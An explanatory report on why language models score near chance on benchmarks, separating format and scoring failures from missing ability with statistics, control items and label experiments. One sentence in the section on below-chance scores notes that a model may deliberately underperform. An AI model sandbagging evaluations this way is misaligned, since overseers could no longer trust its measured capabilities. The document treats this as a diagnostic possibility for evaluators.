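# Near-chance scores in language-model evaluation: telling format failures from missing ability

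## What a chance-level score is and how a prompt reaches the model

Researchers measure what a language model can do mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A program called a harness builds a prompt from each question, runs the model and scores its output. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why many benchmarks use multiple choice. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automated tools for judging whether two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models. Multiple choice avoids this problem because the harness only has to check a letter.

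Guessing earns marks on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model answers 400 four-option questions and gets 104 right, a score of 26%. A program that picked letters at random would get about 100 right. The simplest explanation is that the model lacks the ability tested, but two others fit the score equally well. One is a format failure, where the model can do the task but does not carry out the instructions in the prompt format used (the wording, labels, examples, separators and division into turns). It would do well if the task were laid out differently. The other is a scoring failure, where the harness misreads or mishandles the model's output. The score alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and more than one can be true of the same run.

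### The score that guessing earns

The chance level of a test is the score expected from guessing. With k options and one correct answer, it is 1/k, so 50% on yes/no questions, 25% with four options and 10% with ten. A score is near chance if its confidence interval (the range of plausible underlying scores, given the result and the number of questions) includes the chance level. On a four-option test, 104 right out of 400 is 26%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 30%, so the score is near chance. If the whole interval lies under the chance level, the score is below chance and needs a different explanation, because guessing would rarely produce a score that low.

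Test makers can lower the chance level by adding options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes pooling the options of several questions. If five four-option questions share one list of twenty options, the chance of guessing the answer to any one question falls from 25% to 5%.

The 25% figure for four options holds for every guessing habit only if each letter is correct equally often. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects, is slightly unbalanced. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) reports that D is correct for 26.9% of MMLU questions and A for 22.9%, so a model that always answered D would score 26.9%. If the number of options varies within a test, the chance level is the average of 1/k over all the questions, where k is the number of options for each question. Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guidebook from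 an evaluation team at Hugging Face, uses essentially this calculation.

When questions can have several correct options, the chance level depends on how the guesser chooses. The malware questions in *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a cybersecurity benchmark, have nine options, and a model must pick exactly the right set. A guesser who randomly picks how many options to tick, and then which ones, would score about 0.6%. A guesser who always ticks one random option would score 4.3%, because 39% of the questions have one correct option.

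For open-ended tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a program, Open Evals puts the chance level at zero. A blind guess at a six-digit number, for example, almost never succeeds. The chance level depends on the number of plausible answers, so it stays at about 50% for a yes/no question even if the model replies with a paragraph. A score of zero on an open-ended task is as ambiguous as 26% on a four-option one, because it can mean either that the model cannot solve the problems or that the harness cannot parse its solutions.

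### From dataset to score

A multiple-choice dataset holds each question, its options and an answer key. If the question is which planet is closest to the Sun, and the options are Venus, Mars, Mercury and Earth, the key is C. Keys are sometimes wrong. In *Lecture 12* of a course on training language models, Lambert gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by experts. The official answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth is oganesson, a synthetic element that chemists expect to be a reactive solid. Scattered errors like this lower a strong model's score by a few points. Only a systematic fault would lower it to chance or below, such as a file that numbers the options from one when the harness counts from zero.

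The harness next turns the record into text. It adds an instruction, labels the options and usually ends with a cue such as "Answer:". If the instruction doesn't specify the form of the reply, a model may write "Mercury" where the harness looks for "C". Spaces can matter too. *Your First Task*, a guide from the research group EleutherAI to its Language Model Evaluation Harness, warns task writers not to end their templates with spaces, because the harness inserts its own separator between question and answer.

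Many prompts also contain few-shot examples, which are solved examples placed before the question. The practice dates from when evaluators worked mostly with base models, which have learned only to continue text and may follow a bare question with more questions. Lambert explains that after three to eight solved examples, a base model continues the pattern and supplies an answer. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on instructions and conversations and can answer directly, so evaluators can leave the examples out, which is called zero-shot prompting. By Lambert's account, zero-shot prompting had become the norm for such models by early 2025, but some evaluations still include examples. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), for instance, describes an MMLU test with five examples per question. Evaluators can also run the wrong number of examples by mistake. EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls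 and Troubleshooting* notes that asking for zero examples and leaving the setting blank may give different prompts, because a task can have its own default.

Few-shot examples are inline if they all stand in one message with the question. An inline prompt with one example looks like this:

```
Answer with the letter of the correct option.

Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
A. Oxygen
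B. Carbon dioxide
C. Helium
D. Neon
Answer: B

Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mars
C. Mercury
D. Earth
Answer:
```

Examples are chat-formatted if each one is an earlier exchange between a user and the model, which in this setting has the role of "assistant". The words hardly change, but they sit in different places:

| Piece of text | Inline | Chat-formatted |
|---|---|---|
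| Instruction | Start of the only user message | Separate system message, or start of the first user message |
| Plant question and its options | Same user message | First user message |
| The solved answer, B | Same user message | Assistant message |
| Planet question and its options | Same user message | Second user message |

In the chat-formatted version, the plant question and its answer form a chat history, which is the set of user and assistant turns before the current question. The evaluator wrote the B, but it appears where the model's own earlier reply would be. According to EleutherAI's *Chat Templates*, the harness uses this layout for few-shot examples by default once the user turns on chat formatting, and has an option to switch back to a single message. Experiments comparing the two layouts show that the choice can change scores considerably.

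Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still continues a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) rather than processing separate messages. The chat template turns the conversation into one string by adding markers, such as those that open and close the user's turn. Developers choose these markers before training, and they can differ even between models built from the same base model, as with Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. A harness that applies the wrong markers, or adds the special opening token twice, gives the model a string unlike those it was trained on. If the harness leaves out the last marker, which opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

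Some evaluators omit the chat template. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) left it out of the main experiments because some of the models had none. This gives every model the same text, but the chat-trained models receive it in a format they were not trained for.

The model then generates its output one token at a time until it emits a stop marker or reaches the harness's length limit. This limit often causes problems for models that reason at length before answering. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) describes how such a model can use up the limit on reasoning, so that the text ends before any answer appears. The harness then records a failure, which looks in the score table like an inability to do the task.

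An output can also be complete and well formed but have nothing to do with the question. Some models give the same letter or position regardless of what the options are, a behaviour known as position lock. Swapping the options reveals it. If the options are Venus and Mercury, a model that always answers A will pick Venus in one order and Mercury in the other. Order consistency is the share of items on which a model picks the same content after the swap.

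The harness has to extract an answer from the model's output. Instruction-tuned models tend to wrap the letter in a greeting or an explanation, so the harness searches for it with a text pattern. *Evaluating Monolingual and Multilingual Large Language Models for Greek Question Answering* (2026) uses this method and labels an output "No match" if the search finds nothing. A strict pattern misses correct answers in an unexpected form, and the *LFM2 Technical Report* criticizes open-source harnesses for this. Verma notes that a loose pattern may pick up an intermediate figure instead of the final one in a worked solution to an arithmetic problem. The valid-answer rate, which is the share of outputs that are permitted answers, right or wrong, gives a first indication of extraction problems. Its accuracy depends on the pattern, since a correct answer that the pattern misses counts as invalid.

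Finally, the harness compares the extracted answer with the key. It also needs a rule for outputs it cannot parse. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) counts them as wrong because discarding them would reduce the number of questions behind the score without making this visible. This rule stops a model from raising its score by giving unreadable answers. But it also makes format and scoring failures indistinguishable from missing ability in the final percentage, unless the evaluator reports the valid-answer rate alongside it.

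An evaluator can test the path from prompt to score by adding control items whose correct score is known in advance, such as a request to reply with the letter B. If a competent model appears to fail such an item, the format or the scoring is probably at fault.

### Reading the answer or comparing probabilities

Extraction is necessary only if the harness reads generated text. The alternative is probability scoring, which compares the probabilities that the model gives to candidate texts. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software with access to those numbers can use them without letting the model write anything. *PalmX 2025* (2025) sets out the usual procedure for multiple choice. The harness appends each letter in turn to the prompt and computes how likely the model was to continue that way. If P is the prompt and a candidate C consists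 of the tokens c₁ to cₖ, the score of C is

log p(C | P) = log p(c₁ | P) + log p(c₂ | P, c₁) + … + log p(cₖ | P, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

and the candidate with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The candidates can also be the full option texts. Longer texts then tend to score lower because each further token adds another negative term, and evaluators often correct for length. It is even possible to drop the question. To test grammar, a harness can compare the probability of "The keys are on the table" with that of "The keys is on the table".

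The two methods can disagree about a single item. Suppose that after the planet question a model assigns a probability of 35% to the word "The", 30% to C, 20% to B, 10% to A and 5% to D. Probability scoring compares only the four letters and records C, which is correct. If the model generates its most likely continuation, the reply starts with "The", and its score depends on what follows and on whether the extraction pattern can extract an answer from it.

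Probability scoring therefore gives a usable signal from models that cannot yet answer in the expected format, and Lambert describes it as the standard for models fresh from pretraining. Open Evals adds that it slightly inflates the scores of small models that would have written something outside the list of options. Format can also cause problems for probability scoring, because the harness reads the probabilities at one position in the text. Verma warns that the answer letter may not belong at that position when a chat template is used, which makes the probabilities there a poor guide to what the model would have answered.

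Evaluators often have to score generated answers because many companies that sell access to their models do not release the probabilities. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of regional knowledge in many languages, scores generated answers partly for this reason. Its prompt tells the model to put a letter inside a specified tag. The paper concedes that the score may mix knowledge with instruction following, but calls instruction following a minimal requirement for a modern model. That is a fair standard for a product that has to follow instructions anyway, but a weaker defence of a claim about knowledge, since a model that knows the answer and omits the tag gets the same mark as one that does not know.

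### What a false low score can do

Most published claims about what models cannot do rest on near-chance scores. If a researcher reports that models of a certain size lack some grammatical or logical ability, but the prompt format caused the low score, others may spend time trying to explain a gap that does not exist. Biderman and colleagues stress that a layout that suits one model can hurt another. The choice of prompt can therefore change which model scores higher, which can affect what people decide to study, adopt or deploy.

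A falsely low score is more dangerous in safety assessments because a low score there is reassuring. CSET's *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that commit them to certain actions if a model scores high on tests of risk. If the harness cut off a model's answers, the resulting low score would not trigger these commitments, whatever the model knew about viruses or computer intrusion. Regulators have started to address this problem. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that the EU AI Code of Practice requires signatories to minimise under-elicitation, the failure of tests to bring out what a model can do, and that the code's examples of suitable measures include prompt engineering and adjusting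 the computation a model may use while answering.

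## What guessing, invalid answers and fixed answers each predict

### Testing a score against chance

A model that guesses every answer will rarely score exactly the chance level. On 400 four-option questions the expected number of right answers is 100, but luck typically moves it by eight or nine. The binomial test allows for this. If a model answers n questions by independent guesses, each with a probability c of being right, the probability of exactly x right answers is

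P(X = x) = C(n, x) · cˣ · (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ˣ

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x questions out of n. Adding these probabilities from the observed score upwards gives the probability that a guesser would do at least as well. For 104 right out of 400 it is about 34%, so the score is no evidence of anything beyond guessing.

A confidence interval makes the same comparison in another form. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain that a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects a hypothetical score if and only if the matching 95% interval excludes it. By the textbook formula, the interval around a score near c extends about 1.96 · √(c(1 − c)/n) in each direction:

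| Number of questions | Half-width at 50% (two options) | Half-width at 25% (four options) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 8.5 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 1,444 | 2.6 points | 2.2 points |

A model whose true accuracy on two-option questions is 55% will therefore usually be indistinguishable from one that guesses on a 100-question test, but almost never on a 1,444-question one. Readers often have to check this themselves. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) states that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

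The textbook formula approximates the binomial distribution by a normal curve, which works badly on small tests. In simulations with a known true accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues found that the formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The formula is least reliable near 0% and 100%. If a model solves none of 20 open-ended problems, the interval has zero width, even though 20 failures don't prove that the model can never solve one. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which for 0 out of 20 runs from 0% to about 16%. The choice matters less near 50%. For 50 right out of 100, the half-width is 9.6 points with the Wilson interval and 9.8 with the textbook formula.

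Both formulas also assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one passage are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Running 100 questions five times each also gives less information than running 500 different questions once. A guide on the engineering blog of the job site Indeed shows that k runs per question multiply the width of the interval by √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k), where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same question. With five runs and ρ = 0.5, the half-width for 100 two-option questions falls from 9.8 to 7.6 points. With 500 different questions, it would be 4.4 points.

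### Showing that a model really is at chance

A near-chance score is compatible with guessing, but it may be equally compatible with modest ability. In *TASTE*, a recent benchmark, frontier models choose which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred, across 92 pairs. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) report that the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and that almost all models were within two standard deviations of chance. For 55 correct answers out of 92, the Wilson interval runs from just under 50% to 69%. Fable 5 may therefore be guessing or have some ability, but it is unlikely to match the 77% that Baig and colleagues estimate for human researchers.

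To support the claim that a model is at chance, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. The evaluator first sets a margin, the smallest departure from chance that would matter. One test is of the hypothesis that the true score is above chance by at least the margin, and the other is of the hypothesis that it is below chance by at least the margin. If both hypotheses are rejected, the model's score is equivalent to chance within that margin. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) notes that, at the 5% level, the procedure succeeds when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin on either side of chance.

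Suppose the margin is 5 points on a two-option test, so the interval has to fit between 45% and 55%. A score of 52 out of 100 has a 90% interval of about 44% to 60%. This excludes neither guessing nor a 10-point advantage over it, so the test was too small to distinguish them. A score of 729 out of 1,444, or 50.5%, has an interval of about 48.3% to 52.6%, which falls within those limits.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies the method to claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, and points out that a claim of equivalence requires a minimum sample size. With a 5-point margin on two-option questions, a test needs at least 271 questions even if the score is exactly 50%. It needs about 860 for a model that truly guesses to have an 80% chance of passing. Many tests that people cite as showing an inability are smaller than that.

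In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and asked them whether anything had changed. Ferrara measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher "something changed" score than an unaltered one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was about 0.5007 over 11,216 paired trials, and an equivalence test put the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. Ferrara also confirmed that the procedure could detect the ability, because a model specially trained for the task classified all 200 test trials correctly.

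Even a successful equivalence test doesn't show why the model is at chance. One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that Ferrara could score. Its AUROC was therefore exactly 0.5, and a larger sample would not have changed that. But its stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647, so its output contained information about the alteration even though its yes-or-no answers did not.

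### Why one score cannot separate ability from format

A simple formula connects the score to the possible causes. Let f be the share of items on which the model follows the instruction, p its accuracy on those items and g its score on the rest. The overall score is then

S = f · p + (1 − f) · g

Take a score of 28% on a four-option test. If the model follows the instruction every time, f is 1 and p is 28%, so the model knows almost nothing. But p could also be 90%. If the model guesses on the remaining items, g is 25% and f is (28 − 25)/(90 − 25), or about 5%. If the remaining outputs are invalid and count as wrong, g is 0 and f is 28/90, or about 31%. Intermediate values work too:

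| Accuracy when the model follows the instruction (p) | Share followed (f) if the rest are guesses | Share followed (f) if the rest are invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 12% | 56% |
| 70% | 7% | 40% |
| 90% | 5% | 31% |

All of these models get 28%. The formula has three unknowns, and the score gives only one equation. A larger test would measure S more precisely but would not help tell the rows apart.

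The valid-answer rate makes it easy to spot a model that often gives invalid answers (last column), such as one that gives permitted answers to only 31% of the questions. *Intention Collapse* (2026) reports this rate beside accuracy for that reason. The rate does not help identify a model that ignores the question and prints a random letter (middle column), because all of that model's answers are valid.

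When invalid outputs count as wrong, dividing the score by the valid-answer rate gives the accuracy on valid answers. Indeed's guide reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, scored 63.6% on biology questions when it answered directly and 46.2% when it reasoned first. Formatting could account for the whole 17-point difference, because 31% of the reasoned replies had the wrong format, compared with 2% of the direct ones. Dividing each score by its valid-answer rate gives about 67% with reasoning and 65% without.

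This correction assumes that the invalid replies would have been right as often as the valid ones, which may be false. A model may break the required format mainly on hard questions, where it reasons at greater length, and its accuracy on the valid replies then overstates its ability on the full set. An evaluator can check this only by getting answers to the same questions in another way.

Researchers who study perception have long dealt with a similar problem. In a typical experiment, a person hears a faint tone in one of two intervals and has to say which. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the standard formula for the proportion of correct responses at stimulus level x:

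ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(x)

Here γ is the guess rate (0.5 with two alternatives), λ is the rate of lapses (errors unrelated to the stimulus), and F(x) rises from 0 to 1 as the stimulus gets stronger. If a language model guesses whenever it does not know the answer or does not follow the instruction, this formula is equivalent to the mixture formula, with λ = (1 − f)(1 − γ).

Unlike someone reading a benchmark table, the experimenter can control x. When the tone is loud enough for anyone to hear, F(x) is close to 1 and the remaining errors are lapses. Very easy questions serve the same purpose for a language model. If p is close to 100%, the formula becomes S = f + (1 − f) · g. If a model scores 28% on trivial four-option questions and guesses whenever it does not follow the instruction, its f is only 4%. The questions must be trivial for the model being tested, though. *Lapses in perceptual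 decisions reflect exploration* does not automatically count errors on the easiest stimuli as lapses, because low sensitivity can also cause them.

### The pattern that each behaviour leaves

Invalid outputs lower a guessing model's score below chance. If v is the valid-answer rate and there are k options, a model that guesses whenever it gives a valid answer scores v/k. With four options and a valid-answer rate of 60%, it would score 15%. On 400 questions, the 95% interval would run from about 12% to 19%, well below chance. Accuracy on the valid answers would still be 25%, which would indicate that they are guesses.

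Invalid outputs can also bring a capable model's score down to the chance level by coincidence. A model that gives valid answers to only 28% of the questions, and is right on 90% of those, scores about 25%. A valid-answer rate that low is extreme, but the rate varies between models. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, most models gave valid answers close to 100% of the time, while the older LLaVA-1.5 fell as low as 56% in one format.

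A model that always gives the same answer scores the share of questions for which that answer is correct. Always answering D on MMLU scores the 26.9% mentioned earlier, but a fixed answer can score much further from chance. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) checked a pilot set of 250 pairs in which a model had to pick the better of two designs, texts or products. The better item was in slot A in 95.6% of the pairs, so always answering A would have scored 95.6%, and always answering B would have scored 4.4%. When they assigned the slots at random, the share of pairs with the better item in slot A fell to about 47%.

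Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, prove that a guesser who picks uniformly at random from m labels is right with probability 1/m, however unbalanced the answer key is. An evaluator can therefore tell a fixed answer from uniform guessing by splitting the results by correct letter. On four-option questions, a uniform guesser gets about 25% of the items right whether the correct letter is A, B, C or D, while a model that always answers A gets all of the A items right and none of the others. The evaluator can also count how often the model gives each letter, which is simpler and doesn't require the key.

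An evaluator can learn more by asking each two-option question in both orders. Order consistency is the share of questions on which the model chooses the same option both times, regardless of its position. It is near 1 for a model that answers by content, 0.5 for one that guesses at random, and 0 for one that always picks the same position. Many models only lean towards one position. If a model ignores the content and answers A with probability a, its order consistency is 2a(1 − a), or 0.18 when a is 0.9.

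Order consistency and accuracy have to be read together. The table gives the expected share of questions with each combination of answers, where "A twice" and "B twice" mean that the model is right in one order and wrong in the other:

| Behaviour | Right twice | Wrong twice | A twice | B twice | Order consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 100% |
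| Prefers content for a reason unrelated to correctness | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 50% |
| Guesses | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Always answers A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| Knows half the answers, otherwise answers A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 75% |

Three of these behaviours give an accuracy of exactly 50%, but they call for different conclusions. If a model always answers A, its score is no evidence about its ability, because its answers do not depend on the options. The same may be true if the model guesses, since it may be unable to use the format. A model that consistently prefers the longer option, for example, is reading both options and choosing between them on the wrong grounds. This is the strongest evidence of missing ability the swap can provide, although the model may also have misunderstood which property the question is about. Measured values of order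 consistency appear below, in the comparison of prompted answers with sentence probabilities.

An order consistency of 0.5 can come from guessing or, as in the last row of the table, from a model that can answer half the questions without guessing. The four outcome columns distinguish the two cases. Like accuracy, these shares have sampling error. With 100 swapped pairs, an order consistency near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

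### Scores below chance

A below-chance score is often more informative than a near-chance one. If a model gives only valid answers on a balanced two-option test and scores 10%, it must have information about the right answers, because reversing its choices would give a score of 90%.

A score below chance can be luck, which evaluators should rule out first. When a model guesses, the 95% interval around its score falls entirely below the chance level about 2.5% of the time. A model that guesses throughout MMLU's 57 subjects can therefore be expected to have such an interval on one or two of them.

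Invalid output is the most ordinary systematic cause, and it shows up as a low valid-answer rate. If that rate is close to 100%, a reversed or shifted label is a plausible explanation. On a yes/no test, a harness that confuses the two labels turns an accuracy of p into 1 − p. A shifted key on a four-option test lowers the score further. With the numbering mismatch described earlier, every correct answer moves to the next option, and the last one moves off the list. A model that is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly would score about 2.5%, because it gets credit only when an error matches the wrong key. A weaker model makes more errors that match the wrong key, so a shifted key can rank models in reverse order of ability.

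If the labels are right, the model may have a systematic preference for wrong answers. For example, a model that relies on associating iron with weight will say that a pound of iron is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, whichever option comes first. On a test made up of such questions, a model can score far below 50%, and its order consistency will be near 1. Test makers produce the same effect when they keep only questions that an earlier model got wrong. TASTE may contain a milder version of it. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals responded to different research questions. When both proposals responded to the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered it. Such a preference can cancel out real ability elsewhere in the test and leave the total score near chance.

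A model that knows the answers and deliberately underperforms can also score below chance.

### How trying many formats raises the baseline

If a near-chance score might be a format failure, the natural response is to try other formats and see whether one works. But the best of several scores is higher than a typical one even if the model guesses every time. Yauney and Mimno therefore compare the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. Let F(x) be the probability that one guesser gets at most x of n questions right. All t guessers stay at or below x with probability F(x)ᵗ, so the expected accuracy of the best one is

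E[best] = (1/n) · Σ x · [F(x)ᵗ − F(x − 1)ᵗ]

with the sum running over x from 0 to n. If t is 1, this is the ordinary chance level.

If a model guesses independently on 100 two-option questions in each of 20 formats, its expected score in each format is 50%, but its expected best score is about 59%. The probability of scoring 60% or more in any given format is only 2.8%, so such a score would look like good evidence of ability if only one format had been tested. With 20 formats, the probability that at least one score reaches 60% is 1 − (1 − 0.028)²⁰, or about 44%. To keep the risk of a false discovery below 5%, the evaluator would have to require at least 65 right answers from the best format.

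The adjustment matters most on small tests. Yauney and Mimno calculate that 10 tries on 100 two-option questions raise the expected best score to 57.5%, while reaching that score on 1,000 questions would take more than 10,000 tries. In their main experiment, they tested six small models, compressed to 4-bit precision, with up to 200 prompts on each of 16 tasks. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance level in 255 of 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples. In 56 of those 255, or 22%, it failed to beat the best-of-many baseline. The share was lower when Yauney and Mimno re-analysed other researchers' results. It was 3.3% and 6.0% on two collections of tasks where the researchers had tried 10 prompts, and 9.8% for a 70-billion-parameter model with 320 templates. Such cases are concentrated where scores are close to chance, which is also where someone would look for a format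 failure.

By the same reasoning, the lowest of 20 guessers on 100 two-option questions is expected to score about 41%, so guessing alone produces a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst formats. A wide spread across formats is therefore not enough to diagnose a format failure on a small test. The formula assumes that the 20 sets of guesses are independent, but one model's answers tend to overlap across prompts. A model that answers A in every format, for example, gets the same score all 20 times. This overlap narrows the spread and makes the best-of-many baseline somewhat too strict.

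In experiments, the inflation is about as large as the theory predicts. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and a program kept whichever of four rewrites scored highest on a selection set of 8 to 256 questions. The improvement was smaller on questions outside that set, by roughly the ratio that a model of random noise implied. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines the same inflation on leaderboards and finds that a correction reduces it but leaves models with nearly equal scores hard to rank.

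The simplest remedy is to choose the format on one set of questions and report its score on another. The ordinary chance level then applies, because the second set played no part in the choice. If there are too few questions to split, the evaluator can average over the formats instead of choosing among them. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, recommend this for instruction wordings and option orders, which are interchangeable for the purposes of the reported result. They don't average over settings that the result names, such as the number of solved examples. Averaging removes the selection effect, since a model that guesses in every format still has an expected average of 50%. But it can also hide a format failure. If a model scores 90% in one format and guesses in the other 19, its expected average is only 52%. An evaluator who suspects that only one format works should retest that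 format on new questions.

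## Experiments that change answer labels, instructions or content

An evaluator who suspects a format failure can keep the questions the same and change one part of the prompt. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) began by changing the labels in front of the answer options.

### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

Lim and Lim tested 20 instruction-tuned open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question. They presented each question with three sets of labels, which for MMLU were A to D, 1 to 4 and I to IV. They instructed the models to pick the correct option and respond with only the letter, number or Roman numeral. They counted an answer as correct only if the output matched the right label exactly.

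Mean accuracy on MMLU was 42.2% with letters, 63.1% with numbers and 32.6% with Roman numerals. Five models fell below 25% with letters and ten with Roman numerals, but none did with numbers. Individual models differed widely:

| Model | Letters | Numbers | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.1% | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.9% | 79.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 44.7% | 39.5% |
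| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1% | 65.4% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5% | 80.6% | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 25.7% | 49.6% | 8.4% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.03% | 64.4% | 0.00% |

Mistral 7B v0.1 scored 25.7% on MMLU with letters as answer labels, but it got almost half of the same questions right with numbers, so its near-chance score was no evidence that it lacked the knowledge. A score of 0.03% looks suspicious, whereas 25.7% looks like ordinary guessing. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the 95% interval for that score runs from about 24.9% to 26.4% and includes the chance level.

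Large models were also sensitive to the choice of answer labels. Llama 3.1 70B scored 72 points lower with Roman numerals than with numbers, while the 1B model from the same family scored about five points lower. Lim and Lim ran the 70B-class models on only about 700 MMLU questions, but sampling error on a test of that size is no more than about four points.

The valid-answer rates that Lim and Lim report for MMLU-Pro explain much of the pattern. On average, 99% of outputs were permitted labels when the options were labelled with numbers, but only 51% when they were labelled with letters and 44% with Roman numerals. Many models wrote numbers whatever the prompt asked for. Llama 3.1 8B gave a permitted letter 15% of the time, but a letter or a number 91% of the time, so it may often have written "2" where the harness expected "B".

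Dividing the score by the valid-answer rate is misleading for Llama 3.1 8B. With letters as answer labels, the model scored 8.4% on MMLU-Pro, and about 56% of its valid answers were correct. With numbers as labels, almost all of its answers were valid and it scored 39.4%, so 56% probably overstates its accuracy on the whole test.

Some of the MMLU-Pro figures contain errors. The paper lists an accuracy of 30.45% but a valid-answer rate of 0.00% for Phi-3 14B with letters, which is impossible under exact matching. The MMLU accuracies are therefore safer evidence.

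### Questions with the options left blank

In another experiment, Lim and Lim tested 17 of the models with the text of the options deleted, leaving the question, the instruction and four bare labels. This makes every question a control item. A model that follows the instruction has to pick a label blindly, so its expected score is 25%, or within a couple of points of that if it always picks the same label.

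The mean scores were 13.9% with letters, 23.3% with numbers and 13.0% with Roman numerals. Blind guessing would average about 25%, so the means near 13% reflect invalid outputs. If the models guessed whenever they gave a valid answer, their valid-answer rates were about 56%, 93% and 52%. Mistral 7B v0.1 scored 0.4% with letters and 24.9% with numbers, which suggests that it picked a letter on about 2% of the questions and a number on nearly all of them. The mean with numbers fell below 25% because of the two Phi-3 models. The other 15 models averaged 25.1%.

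Lim and Lim's experiment does not establish their conclusion that instruction-tuned models cannot execute simple instructions. One of their sample questions asks which structure collects urine in the body. If all four options are blank, "the bladder" is a sensible reply, and so is a remark that the options are missing, but exact matching counts both as wrong. This objection does not explain why the same models almost always picked a label when the labels were numbers. A tendency to answer with numbers, rather than an ability to follow the instruction, may explain that result, since many of the models also wrote numbers when the prompt asked for letters.

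The experiment is still a useful check on an evaluator's prompt and harness. If the score with blank options is far below chance, the model gives invalid answers or the harness fails to read valid ones. If it is far above chance, something in the prompt reveals the answers, or the model has memorized the test. A score at chance rules out fewer problems, because a model with a position lock also gets about 25%.

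### Removing the instruction or adding examples

Lim and Lim also tried the reverse, keeping the options and removing the instruction. Across the same 17 models, mean MMLU accuracy fell by 5.7 points with letter labels, 1.9 with numbers and 10.8 with Roman numerals. The drop with letters was not statistically significant because the effect varied widely between models. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 70.4% to 37.8% with letters, but only from 70.8% to 69.6% with numbers. Qwen2.5 1.5B improved from 17.9% to 32.5% with letters.

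The stable score with numbers indicates that Qwen2.5 7B could still answer the questions. Without an instruction to respond with only the label, a model may add the text of the option or an explanation, and exact matching gives no credit for a reply that contains either. This part of the study therefore measures how often a model happens to respond with only the label when the prompt doesn't ask for that.

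Adding three solved examples to the original prompt changed mean MMLU-Pro accuracy by +3.1 points with letter labels, −0.2 with numbers and +3.3 with Roman numerals. None of these changes was statistically significant, and Lim and Lim conclude that examples do not solve the problem. But they tested for a general improvement across 20 models, and a few models improved a great deal. With letters, Llama 3.1 8B gained 26.6 points as its valid-answer rate rose from 15% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B gained almost as much. With numbers, the 8B model had no format problem to begin with, and the examples lowered its accuracy by 13.6 points. The average is therefore a poor guide to how examples will affect a particular model with a suspicious score. The layout of the examples also matters.

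Lim and Lim compared five of the models with their base versions, which had no instruction tuning, to find out where the preference for certain labels comes from. They tested each pair with and without examples, for ten comparisons in total. The tuned model was more accurate on average in nine of them, but the gap between its best and worst labels was smaller in only five. They therefore trace the preference to pretraining.

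### How much of the gap is a scoring failure

Exact matching scores "B.", "B. Kidney", "2" and a refusal the same. Only "2" clearly violates the instruction to give a letter, and a more tolerant scorer might accept the first two. The paper's proportions do not show which of these Phi-3 wrote, only that it almost never wrote a bare letter or number.

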